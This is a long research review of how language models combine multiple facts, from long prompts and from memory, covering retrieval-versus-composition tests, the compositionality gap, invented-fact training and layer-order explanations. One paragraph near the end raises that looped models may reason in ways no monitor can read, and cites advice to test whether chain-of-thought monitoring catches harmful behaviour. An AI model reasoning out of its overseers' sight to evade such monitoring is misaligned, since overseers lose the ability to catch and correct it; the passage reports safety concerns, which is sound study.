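A fairer comparison includes the evidence in both conditions and gives the model similar amounts of text. In a book of a million characters, the embedding retriever had to return 920 of the 5,671 lines to include both planted facts for every Brandade-type question. The researchers compared those lines, about 217,000 characters, with a continuous text of 200,000 characters that also contained both facts. GPT-5 did equally well on both. In five such comparisons at different lengths, GPT-4.1 did 9–34 points worse with the retrieved lines, while GPT-4o did better with them in four. Retrieved lines may be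 more distracting because they resemble the question more than ordinary text does, but the retriever also puts likely evidence near the top.

On 38 answerable questions about scientific papers, all five models scored higher when they read 11 whole papers than when they read three retrieved paragraphs, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference nearly disappeared when the scores included another 12 questions that had no answer, because models given the wrong paragraphs often replied "unanswerable", which was correct for those 12. A two-fact test that includes unanswerable questions should report them separately.

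### The weakest link

Position and distance are hard to separate, because two facts at opposite ends of a prompt are also far apart. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, tried to separate them with prompts of 18 documents, two of which held the needed facts. They divided each prompt into a beginning, a middle and an end of six documents each. In one test, both facts were in the same third, one to five documents apart, and in the other they were in different thirds. The tests used 1,246 two-hop questions from MuSiQue and 402 from NeoQA, a dataset about fictional news events.

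On MuSiQue, changing the distance within a third changed accuracy by 1.87 points on average, while moving both facts to another third changed it by 8.31. When the facts were in different thirds, accuracy was close to the score for the worse of the two positions:

| Model | Both at the beginning (%) | Both in the middle (%) | One in each (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 29.71 | 18.67 | 21.54 |
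| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.67 | 28.15 | 30.12 |

Zhang and colleagues call this the weakest link effect. They say accuracy collapses to the level of the less visible fact, which slightly overstates the drop, because in both rows the split score is about a quarter of the way up from the lower score to the higher one.

The split score is still lower than a simple calculation predicts. Suppose a model finds a fact with probability $b$ at the beginning and $m$ in the middle, independently of the other fact, and then combines the two with probability $c$. The scores would be $cb^2$ with both facts at the beginning, $cm^2$ with both in the middle and $cbm$ with one in each place, so the split score would be the geometric mean of the other two. That gives 23.6% for Ministral and 31.7% for Qwen, both slightly above the measured scores. A poorly placed fact therefore seems to lower the score more than independent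 misses would.

Distance may explain some of this. Facts in the same third were at most 5 documents apart, while facts in different thirds were always 6 or 12 apart. But doubling the distance from 6 to 12, by pairing the beginning with the end instead of the middle, lowered Qwen's score by only one point. Placing the facts in neighbouring documents on either side of a boundary between thirds would separate the effect of distance from the effect of being in different thirds.

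Ebrahimzadeh and Salili argue that spreading facts out makes them harder for a model to find, regardless of their positions. When they scattered ten facts through a full-length prompt, GPT-5 mini found all ten if most were near the ends and none if most were in the middle. They calculate a probability of about one in 100,000 that this was chance. Their calculation treats the ten answers as independent, but they came from one prompt, so a single failure could have spoiled them all. The result also looks like an effect of position, since the model missed the facts when most of them were in the middle.

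### Do models miss the fact or fail to combine it?

Zhang and colleagues then added a sentence telling the model which two documents contained the answer. This should help if the model had failed because it overlooked a fact, but should make little difference if it couldn't combine the facts.

The hint helped most where accuracy had been low. It raised MuSiQue accuracy by 4.83–11.49 points, depending on the model, when both facts were in the last third of the prompt. It also brought the scores for different positions closer together. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models mainly fail to recognise the evidence. They acknowledge that the hint also reduces the number of documents to consider from 18 to two, which could make combining the facts easier.

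Their conclusion explains the effect of position better than the overall error rate. Llama-3.1-8B answered 23.28% of MuSiQue questions correctly with all 18 documents and 40.45% with only the two it needed. Removing the distractors raised accuracy by 17 points, but even without them the model got about 60% of the questions wrong. Strict scoring accounts for some of those errors, since accepting answers with extra words would have raised MuSiQue scores by about 8–15 points. The rest must come mostly from failing to understand or combine the facts.

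Pointing the model to the wrong documents lowered accuracy on MuSiQue but not on NeoQA. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because many NeoQA questions involve two facts that the model can find separately, such as two dates, whereas in MuSiQue the model needs the first fact to identify the second. But NeoQA is also multiple-choice, so the answer options could have helped a misled model find the evidence.

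Written-out reasoning removed most of the harm from distractors. With its thinking mode on, Qwen3-8B did at least as well with 16 distractors as with the two needed documents alone. On NeoQA, thinking mode made its output about six times as long. All the models in this study have at most 32 billion parameters and were given only 18 documents, so the effects may differ in size for large models with very long prompts.

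### Nineteen questions about drugs

Zahn and Chana wrote 19 questions that each require combining two facts from a list of 500 drug facts. The model answered 6 correctly (31.6%) with the whole list in the prompt, 15 (78.9%) with a targeted lookup, and none without any facts. The lookup system stores each fact under its subject and the property it describes, splits the question into two steps, and fetches one fact for each step.

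Nineteen questions are enough to show that the lookup did better, but not by how much. Taken separately, the two scores are compatible with true rates of 13–57% and 54–94%. Because both methods answered the same questions, a stricter test counts only those where one succeeded and the other failed. The published totals allow for anywhere from nine such questions, with the lookup succeeding on all nine, to 17, with the lookup succeeding on 13. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.4% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second.

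The cause is less clear. Zahn and Chana suggest that the model struggled to pick two facts out of 500 similar ones. But in their one-fact test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly with 500 facts in the prompt and with 7,000. This suggests that the number of facts wasn't the main difficulty, although the one-fact test isn't a proper control because they don't name the model that answered the two-fact questions.

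The lookup system also had the advantage of answering in steps. A fairer test would have the model take the same two steps with all 500 facts in its prompt. If that raised its score to about 15, the benefit would come from splitting the question, not from leaving out the other 498 facts.

Ambiguous questions may also have caused errors. One question, about "the IC50 of the drug that inhibits both EGFR and ALK", doesn't specify which target the IC50 is for. An IC50 is the concentration at which a drug halves the activity of a particular target, so a drug that acts on two targets can have two correct values.

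### What current models can do

Lookup in very long prompts is now close to solved. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's own eight-needle test with prompts of 256,000–512,000 tokens, and 96.3% with prompts of 512,000 to a million. The test hides eight similar items in a long conversation and asks for a particular one, so it mostly measures lookup.

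GraphWalks comes closer to measuring composition. It fills the prompt with a list of links between arbitrary points. Its Parents questions ask which points link directly to a given one, and its breadth-first search questions require following links over several steps. According to figures from Anthropic's June 2026 system card that the website Agentpedia quotes, the scores were:

| Model | One step, 1 million tokens (F1) | Several steps, 256,000 tokens (F1) | Several steps, 1 million tokens (F1) |
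|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 68.1 |

At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 18 points lower when it had to follow links over several steps. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of needing one extra fact, because some questions need more than two steps and a single missed link can remove several items from the answer. Many other models score much lower on the several-step questions. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k*, which covers these questions with prompts over 128,000 tokens, lists seven models with an average score of 35 out of 100 and a best score of 80, for Claude Mythos Preview.

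These results suggest that the best models of 2026 can usually combine two plainly stated facts from a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens, especially if they reason in writing first. Claude Opus 5's score of 82.6% on the long texts by Tao and colleagues, which include competing chains, is consistent with this. But none of these tests measures how often a current model, given a million-token prompt, would answer a question like the one about Voss, where nothing in the wording points to the second fact.

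Questions that depend on the whole corpus are harder still. In *CorpusQA*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked questions such as which companies in a set of financial reports meet a certain condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 80% on document sets of up to 128,000 tokens to 51% on sets of up to a million. The same model did worse with a retriever, scoring 56% and 17% at those two sizes. A short list of passages can't contain enough of an answer that is spread across hundreds of documents.

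## Combining facts stored in the model's weights

When a model answers from its weights alone, there is no search or long prompt to blame for a failure. A closed-book test can therefore separate lookup from composition more cleanly than the others. It has four steps:

1. Ask for each fact alone, and keep only the questions for which the model knows both.
2. Ask the joint question and require an immediate answer.
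3. Check that the model really did answer without reasoning first, including reasoning that the user doesn't see.
4. Ask the joint question again, this time letting the model reason in writing.

For example, a model may know that *Hamlet* is set in Denmark and that the capital of Denmark is Copenhagen. The joint question asks for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on 20 such questions. The models knew nearly all the individual facts, but they answered only 11 or 12 of the joint questions correctly in the first wording. Their typical mistake was to stop after the first lookup and answer with the bridge, which is "Denmark" in this example.

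Like most closed-book questions, this one contains a path hint. Such tests measure whether a model can follow a chain that the question spells out, but not whether it would think to look for a local rule about bees.

### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues, who also built Self-Ask, named this kind of failure the *compositionality gap*. They tested GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and counted how often a model failed the joint question despite knowing both facts:

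$$\text{gap}=\frac{\text{questions with both facts known and the joint answer wrong}}{\text{questions with both facts known}}$$

Some papers seem to use a different denominator for the gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), which found the gap in newer models too, defines it as a proportion of all examples. Suppose a model knows both facts for 120 of 200 questions and answers 48 of those 120 correctly. It fails on the other 72, which are 60% of the questions it had the facts for but 36% of all the questions. On the second measure, a model can have a small gap just because it knows very few of the facts.

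Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, published the counts needed for the first measure. They used MQuAKE, a set of questions about real people and things that need up to four facts. The gaps work out as follows:

| Model | Two facts (%) | Three facts (%) | Four facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 56 | 73 | 81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41 | 59 | 59 |

These figures may be too low, because a model can also get a joint question right by remembering the answer.

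### Keeping out memorised answers

One of the 20 chains in the small-model test links the Eiffel Tower to France and France to Paris. A model hardly needs the France step to answer "Paris", because so much text about the tower mentions Paris. Asking about each fact separately doesn't reveal this shortcut.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a dataset called SOCRATES to exclude such cases. One example question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. If her name and "United States" often occur in the same training text, a model might connect the two without working out the year. The researchers therefore removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training, and questions that a model could guess. They tested 41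 models on the remaining 7,232 cases. They also estimated that about 85% of the questions that Press and colleagues had used were open to shortcuts.

With these filters, GPT-4o combined the facts in only 7.6% of cases when it had to answer immediately, but in 92.8% when it wrote out its reasoning. Success also varied with the type of bridge. The best models succeeded more than 80% of the time when the bridge was a country, but only about 6% when it was a year. An average over all questions therefore depends heavily on the mix of bridges, so testers should report results for each type separately.

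A filter that takes less work is to remove part of the question and check whether the model still answers correctly. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) collected 82,020 questions such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" They dropped a question if the model still gave the right answer to "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is". This removed 10–14% of the questions, depending on the model. The filter catches strong associations and popular guesses, but a model that has memorised the answer to the full question can still pass.

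### Facts in the prompt and facts in memory

In ImplicitHop, a test by Detkov and colleagues, the three open models working without written reasoning combined two facts every time when the prompt contained them, but only 37–64% of the time from memory. Both scores fell as questions required more facts. With the facts in the prompt, the models still answered at least 94% of three-fact questions correctly, while from memory they correctly answered at most 12% of questions that needed four or more facts. On six-fact questions, they scored 4–29% from the prompt and 2–6% from memory.

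The two-fact scores from memory are much higher than GPT-4o's on SOCRATES, perhaps partly because the filter was looser. Detkov and colleagues removed a chain if Wikidata directly linked two items that should have been connected only through a third. But two items can appear together in many texts without a direct Wikidata link, so the real ability to combine remembered facts may be lower than 37–64%.

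The same three models named a point exactly two steps away in a random graph only 9–40% of the time, although the prompt contained every connection. Detkov and colleagues don't explain why this was so much harder than combining two Wikidata facts, but the design of the tasks suggests some reasons.

A Wikidata question names the relation to follow at each step. "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" requires finding a director and then a birth year, each of which has one value. A graph question specifies only the number of steps. The prompt lists roughly 80 unlabelled connections among 50–60 points, an average of three per point. The model has to choose a neighbour of the starting point, then follow another connection from that neighbour to a point that is neither the start nor one of the start's direct neighbours.

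About eight points lie exactly two steps from a typical starting point, so a model that named a random point would be right about 14% of the time. The weakest of the three models therefore did no better than guessing. At three steps, random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The models scored 12–24%, so none clearly beat chance.

Smaller models can struggle to combine facts even when the prompt states them in ordinary sentences. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. One test gives the birth years of three people, pairs each of them with a new person born in the same year, and asks when one of the new people was born. Most models scored within five percentage points of the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years, and the best reached only about 50%. Yet all the models were at least 99% accurate when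 the prompt stated the requested birth year directly.

These were *base models*, trained to predict text but not given the further training that turns them into assistants. The perfect score that Detkov and colleagues report for two facts in the prompt therefore applies to larger or more fully trained models, and designers shouldn't assume a small model will match it.

### Training models on invented facts

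Nobody can search all the text that a commercial model has read, so even a careful filter leaves some doubt about real facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by teaching existing models invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The question that combines these two facts is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

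The researchers made 693 such pairs of facts and phrased each training question in 30 ways. For 450 pairs, the training also included the joint question, to show the models how to combine facts. For the other 243, the models learned only the single facts, and the researchers saved the joint questions for the test.

The four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned the individual facts. They usually answered new questions that required combining two facts when they wrote out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they didn't. So a model that had learned about Mira Voss and the Tarn ban from separate documents might be able to recite both facts but not combine them in an immediate answer.

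But the failure depended on how the models had acquired the facts. When both facts appeared in the same training document, Llama 3 8B could answer some of the joint questions without reasoning. It could also do so without special training when the prompt contained the facts.

Llama 3 8B also had some success when only one of the two facts was invented. It learned invented facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". Answering a joint question, such as who created her favourite language, also required a real fact, in this case that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled over 99% of the first facts and about 65% of the second. It answered about 20% of the joint questions correctly when it had to answer immediately. Assuming each correct answer required both facts, it combined them in about 31% of the cases where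 it could recall both (0.20 / 0.65). It couldn't have memorised the answers, because the first facts were invented. This is strong evidence that models can combine facts internally, even if they often fail.

### Which fact has to be familiar?

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* trained models from scratch on short biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography included six facts, such as a birthday and an employer, and each person had one friend and one enemy. Some people also appeared in *joint contexts*, which are texts that combine two facts, for example by giving the birthday of someone's friend. The others appeared only in statements of single facts.

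For people who never appeared in joint contexts, the models recalled up to 97% of the single facts but answered only about 1% of the two-fact questions correctly. The researchers tried nine ways of writing the joint contexts, and none raised this accuracy. Increasing the model's size from 124 million to 774 million parameters didn't help either, though even the largest model was very small by current standards.

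For people who did appear in joint contexts, accuracy on two-fact questions reached 83%, but the models may have done this without combining facts. The texts that helped left out the friend's name and linked the person directly to the answer, which a model can learn as another single fact. Texts that named the friend gave only 8% accuracy when used alone. The paper suggests that the models learned associations about particular people, not a general way of combining facts.

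A person without joint contexts always had a friend without joint contexts, so this experiment can't show whether the first fact or the second was the obstacle. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, separated the two. They trained a small model on 40,000 facts linking meaningless symbols and on 273,600 two-fact chains. They kept 5% of the facts out of all the training chains, although the model still learned them as single facts. They then tested new chains with a standard network and with a *looped* one, which passes its results through the same layers a second time:

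| First fact appeared in training chains | Second fact appeared in training chains | Standard network | Looped network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Reached 100% | 100 |
| No | Yes | Improved late in training | 97 |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97 |
| No | No | Near chance | 84 |

The second fact was the obstacle for the standard network. The network had to be trained to use that fact as the second step of a chain, as well as learning the fact by itself.

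This pattern fits the other two studies. In the failed experiment by Balesni and colleagues, the model had never used the second fact in a chain. In the successful experiment, the second fact was real, such as who created Scala, and ordinary text gives a model many chances to practise using real facts indirectly. This explanation is still a guess, because nobody checked how often such chances appeared in Llama 3's training text.

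The looped results also show that joint contexts aren't always necessary, since a network with a different structure can combine facts it has only seen alone, at least when it has been trained on many other chains. The looped network did less well on sentences built from real Wikidata facts, answering 79% of questions correctly when only the second fact was absent from the training chains and 66% when both were.

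### Why the second lookup fails

A model that answers immediately has to find the bridge in one layer and use it in a later one, whether the facts come from memory or from the prompt. If the model identifies John Lennon as the performer of "Imagine" at layer 20, but the information about Lennon's spouse is stored in layer 10, it can't go back to use that information before answering.

Biran and colleagues looked for signs of this in six models. They copied the model's internal state at a given layer into a separate prompt designed to make the model name whatever the state represents. If the model produced "John Lennon", they concluded that it had found the bridge by that layer. The bridge usually emerged in the early layers, at the last word of "the performer of Imagine". The final answer emerged later, at the end of the question.

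They found the bridge in 41–78% of cases, including many in which the model then answered the joint question incorrectly. So the model had often completed the first lookup but failed at the second, much as the small models did when they answered "Denmark".

The researchers then took the internal state from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier one, and let the model continue from there, which gave it another chance to use the information it had already found. This corrected up to 66% of the failed answers, which is good evidence that many failures were due to the order of the layers. But a question counted as corrected if any combination of layers worked, so the figure reflects the best choice of layers for each question, which a working system couldn't identify in advance.

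Evidence about the timing is weaker. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. The delay was smaller in three of the other models, and in the remaining two the bridge appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

Looking up the first fact too late also can't explain everything that Balesni and colleagues found. If facts were spread randomly across the layers, the first would come before the second about half the time, so models should have answered about half the joint questions correctly, but they performed at chance. The researchers also trained the first facts into layers 0–12 and the second into layers 12–24, which put them in the right order, but the models still failed to combine them.

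They suggest that the bridge may also be in the wrong form. A model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, but it learns to use "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. An internal state that helps the model produce the name may be no use for looking up facts about Hay.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar in their symbolic model. When it answered a single-fact question, its lower layers found the answer and its upper layers only turned it into an output. Training on these questions therefore didn't teach the upper layers to use that fact in a second lookup. Training the upper layers further on single facts, presented as internal states instead of words, greatly improved the model's performance on the chains it had failed.

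Both accounts explain why written reasoning helps so much. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name becomes part of the input text and passes through every layer. It is then available in time for the second lookup, in the same form as in a single-fact question.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tried to build this advantage into a network that doesn't write anything down. They first trained a standard network and two looped ones on single facts about two groups of invented items, but on chains from only the first group. None of these networks ever got more than 1.2% of the second group's chains right. The looped network of Zhang and colleagues had done far better, but it had seen many more training chains for each single fact.

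The paper's new design, called Baton, converts the bridge back into the form of an input word between the two passes. When training rewarded only the final answer, two of Baton's three versions reached a peak accuracy of 98–100% on the second group's questions. This supports the idea that the bridge's form matters.

Language models, however, are normally trained to predict every word. With this training, the best version reached an average peak accuracy of 78% and then declined. By the end, its accuracy ranged from 14% to 86% across six runs. During the decline, the model could still recall both facts but was losing the ability to use the second one in a chain.

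The bridge may also come before the answer less consistently in longer chains. Liu and colleagues found the expected order for two-fact questions, with the bridge appearing around layer 5 of Llama 3 8B and the answer around layer 10. For four-fact questions, the answer often appeared at about layer 4, before the first bridge at about layer 6. They suggest that the model recalls many related facts at once, including the likely answer, and later selects from them. A correct answer to a long question therefore doesn't prove that the model worked through every step.

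### How far stronger models have come

Stronger models are now much better at combining remembered facts without writing anything down. A test from January 2026 used questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60%.

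Gemini's score depended on *filler tokens*, which are extra text with no useful content. In this case, the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

Repeating the question several times worked about as well. Neither method gives the model more layers. When the model processes a later word, each layer can use only what lower layers computed for earlier words, so layer 10 still can't use a bridge that emerges at layer 20. The extra words let the model run the same lookups in more places, which may raise the chance that one of them finds the bridge early enough. A test that allows no filler may therefore underestimate what a model can do internally.

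Gemini 3 Pro has no setting to switch reasoning off, so the test started the answer for the model, limited the output to 20 tokens and marked any response with visible reasoning as wrong. Hidden reasoning might still have raised the score. However, Gemini did no better than chance on four-hop questions, which would be surprising if it had used hidden reasoning.

Claude Opus 4.5 recalled single facts much more reliably than it combined them without written reasoning. It answered 96.8% of the multi-hop questions correctly when it could reason in writing, but without reasoning it did worse on two-hop questions than the older Opus 4, which got 31%. Missing knowledge can explain almost none of that failure, because Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly.

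A related test shows that the difficulty lies mainly in using one result to look up the next. When the models only had to add two remembered numbers, such as an element's atomic number and a person's age at death, Opus 4.5 answered 85.7% of questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 89.0%. When they had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, Opus 4.5 fell to 7.3% and Gemini 3 Pro to 36.0%. Both versions require two remembered facts, but the second adds a lookup that can't start until the model has the sum.

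### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, Subramani tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 24 prompts that required an immediate answer. Subramani ran two of the prompts 50 times each and the rest 20 times each, for 540 answers in total. The older GPT-5.6 Sol received the same prompts. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any answer, and Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

Four of the prompts form a series. The shortest asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one who gave his name to the airport serving Belgrade. The others describe Belgrade less and less directly:

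| The question starts from | Steps, including the letter count | Astra correct (%) | Sol correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100 | 30 |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 4 | 70 | 0 |
| The same capital, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20 | 0 |

Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when at least one of the facts is fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. The two lowest non-zero scores above 4% may be luck, because most surnames have four to nine letters and a model guessing one of the matching elements would be right about one time in six.

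The test can't show how reliable Astra is across different questions, because running one prompt 50 times only measures how consistently the model answers that prompt. Subramani wrote the prompts by hand, published the most instructive examples in detail, and calls the test unsystematic. The hop labels on the charts may also be too low by one. Astra might have skipped some steps, for instance by associating Ulm directly with the Danube, although Subramani thinks this is unlikely for most of the questions. Astra also never managed to decode a short scrambled message without reasoning, so there are clear limits to what it can work out internally.

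A broader test also found a large improvement. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) ran Astra on 37 benchmarks without written reasoning, including one that requires several lookups in a row. It estimates that Astra can succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about 15–40 minutes. The exact length is hard to estimate because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. The same researchers had earlier predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

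Subramani suspects that Astra's improvement comes from a looped design. A second pass would give the model another chance to use a bridge that it had found too late, and its internal state can carry more information between passes than a single written word can. This explanation fits the training studies, but Raschka, who writes about how language models work, treats the reports about Astra's architecture as rumours. Zhang and Chen's experiments also show that looping alone doesn't guarantee success. The test shows that Astra has improved, but the cause will remain unclear until OpenAI publishes the design.

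Subramani argues that if looping is the cause, OpenAI should worry more about looped models because they can do more reasoning that nobody can read. Balesni and colleagues warn that two-hop tests can mislead in both directions and recommend checking directly whether someone monitoring an agent's written reasoning can catch harmful behaviour.

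## Telling a failed search from a failed combination

A model can fail a corpus test because it didn't find the facts or because it didn't combine them, whereas a closed-book test involves no search. To tell the two failures apart, testers can ask the same questions several times and change only the text that the model receives.

Suppose a test has 200 questions like the one about Mira Voss, and a model gets these invented scores:

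| What the model receives with the question | Correct, of 200 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (closed-book) | 4 |
| Only the passage about the person | 6 |
| Only the passage about the rule | 14 |
| Both gold passages | 180 |
| Both gold passages among distractors | 150 |
| Whatever its own search returns | 100 |

The low scores with no passage or one passage confirm that the questions need both facts, which the behavioral necessity rate also measures. If the model had scored 120 with the rule alone, its later scores would be little evidence of whether it can combine facts.

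The model gets 20 questions wrong when it is given only the two gold passages. It doesn't have to search for anything, so in each case it misread a fact, failed to combine the two facts, or was given a faulty question. Asking for each fact separately, with its passage in the prompt, shows which errors are misreadings. A person should check the questions behind the other errors for loopholes.

Adding distractors reduces the number of correct answers by another 30, because the model overlooks a needed fact or uses the wrong one. Making the model rely on its own search reduces it by 50 more. Comparing these two results is fair only if the distractors resemble what the search returns. One way to ensure this is to take the search's top ten passages and replace the lowest-ranked distractors with any missing gold passages. Every run also needs the same instructions and the same space for written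 reasoning.

Showing the model only the two gold passages hints that they belong together. When Voss's beekeeping and Tarn's ban are the only facts in the prompt, the model can hardly miss the connection. Some of the 30 errors that appear with distractors may therefore come from missing that connection, even though the model read both sentences.

### Splitting 100 errors

Testers can also split the results of the final run by what the search found. Suppose it returned both facts for 120 of the 200 questions:

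| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts retrieved | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| At least one fact missing | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| All questions | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Overall accuracy is 100/200, or 50%. When the model has both facts, accuracy is 90/120, or 75%. The search accounts for 70 of the 100 errors, those in which a fact was missing. The 10 correct answers without both facts may come from guessing, memory or another passage that states the same fact.

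A perfect search would fix 50 of those 70 errors, which matches the gain in the control runs. It would give the model both facts for the other 80 questions, and at the same 75% accuracy the model would answer 60 of them correctly instead of 10. For the remaining 20 questions, the search missed a fact, but the model would have failed even with both facts.

In general, let $r$ be the share of questions for which the search finds both facts, $c$ the accuracy on those questions and $g$ the accuracy on the rest. Then

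$$\text{accuracy}=rc+(1-r)g.$$

A perfect search would raise accuracy to $c$, assuming that the questions it now misses are no harder to answer than the others. Perfect combination would raise it to $r+(1-r)g$. Comparing these two ceilings shows which repair is worth more, and two systems with the same accuracy can need opposite ones:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts retrieved, of 200 | 120 | 180 |
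| Correct with both facts | 90 | 99 |
| Correct without both facts | 10 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy with perfect search | 75% | 55% |
| Accuracy with perfect combination | 65% | 90.5% |

A better retriever could raise system A's score by at most 25 points and system B's by at most five. On WebDetective, GPT-5 resembled system B, failing 44% of the questions for which it had enough evidence.

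### When the right passage seems to lack the fact

This split assumes that a system with the gold passage has the fact. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) tested that assumption on 2,417 MuSiQue questions in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*. At each step, GPT-4.1-mini wrote a sub-question and BM25 fetched three passages for it. GPT-4.1-mini then judged, without seeing the answer, whether all the passages gathered so far were enough to answer the sub-question.

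| Outcome | Steps, of 6,401 | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gold passage missing | 1,962 | 30.7 |
| Gold passage found, but fact judged absent | 1,749 | 27.3 |
| Gold passage found and fact judged present | 2,690 | 42.0 |

Mo and colleagues call a step a retrieval failure if the system did not retrieve the gold passage, and an extraction failure if it retrieved the passage but did not extract the fact. Extraction failures make up 47% of the two combined, so Mo and colleagues conclude that even a perfect retriever would leave nearly half of the failures unresolved.

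Mo and colleagues then tried to repair both kinds of failure. Where the gold passage had been missing, rewording the sub-question and adding three more passages raised accuracy by 8.6 points, and fetching 20 candidates and keeping the three that a reranker scored highest raised it by 25.3 points. Where the system already had the gold passage, accuracy barely changed (−0.5 points). The definitions almost guarantee this result, since a new search can't add a passage that the system already has. It could help only by finding the fact in another passage, and they report that for 97.7% of MuSiQue's extraction failures, no passage in the corpus stated it.

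It would be odd for so many facts to be missing, because MuSiQue built its questions from simpler ones that already had a supporting paragraph. Several other explanations are possible.

The most serious problem is the count of extraction failures. According to an appendix, the system retrieved the gold passage at 3,275 steps, and the judge found the fact in 2,677 of them. The other 598 are extraction failures, which make up about 9% of all steps instead of 27.3%. The lower count includes only failures where the system retrieved the gold passage at that same step, while the higher one also includes failures where it gathered the passage at another step.

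The looser rule counts the system as having the gold passage at 1,164 more steps, but the judge found the fact at only 13 of them. Passages from earlier steps can't explain such a low rate, because the judge saw those too. The rule may be counting gold passages that belong to a different step or that the system found only later. Under the stricter rule, extraction failures are 18% of the steps that the judge called unanswerable. The count of retrieval failures is also too high, because it includes about 455 steps at which the judge found the fact in another passage.

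The number could shrink further because the judge is biased toward labeling facts "absent". People checked 200 of its decisions and disagreed with 16, and in 12 of those the judge had missed a fact they could see. If the sample contained 100 "present" and 100 "absent" decisions, about 12% of the judge's "absent" labels are wrong, or roughly 390 of 3,259. These mistakes are most likely where the gold passage is present, so they could explain a large part of the 598.

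Badly worded sub-questions may explain other failures. MuSiQue stores 2,304 of the sub-questions in shorthand, and GPT-4.1-mini rewrote these in natural language. One became "Who is the performer of Green?", which doesn't specify what kind of work *Green* is. Comparing failure rates on the rewritten sub-questions and the 4,100 that were already in natural language would show how much the wording matters.

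The annotation may also be faulty, since a gold passage might only hint at the fact it is supposed to state. Mo and colleagues note that the failures don't depend much on the retriever. When BM25 and an embedding retriever both found the gold passage, 77% of BM25's extraction failures recurred with the embedding retriever. This rules out a quirk of BM25, but a wrong label, a vague sub-question or a consistent mistake by the judge would also produce failures with both retrievers.

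On HotpotQA, extraction failed in only 3.1% of steps with one retriever and 4.5% with the other. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the figure was 2.7% for comparison questions and 16.6% for multi-step ones. The problem is probably real but much smaller than the headline suggests. Designers who write their own facts can prevent it by checking that each gold passage answers its one-fact question.

Neither kind of failure measures combination, because the judge evaluates each step separately. A result from Mo and colleagues comes closer. They trained a small classifier to imitate the judge, and for 556 questions it flagged no step as lacking its fact. The system still got 31% of these questions wrong. The classifier agreed with the judge only about 79% of the time, so some of these questions did lack a fact, but others must have failed even though all the evidence was available.

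### Errors that remain with perfect evidence

In *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues (2026) ran two of the controls on ChemComp, which has 1,188 one- to four-hop questions drawn from recent chemistry papers. Average accuracy was 34% closed-book and 66% with only the gold passages, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking, reached 73.3%. Khodadad and colleagues conclude that combining facts remains difficult even with perfect retrieval.

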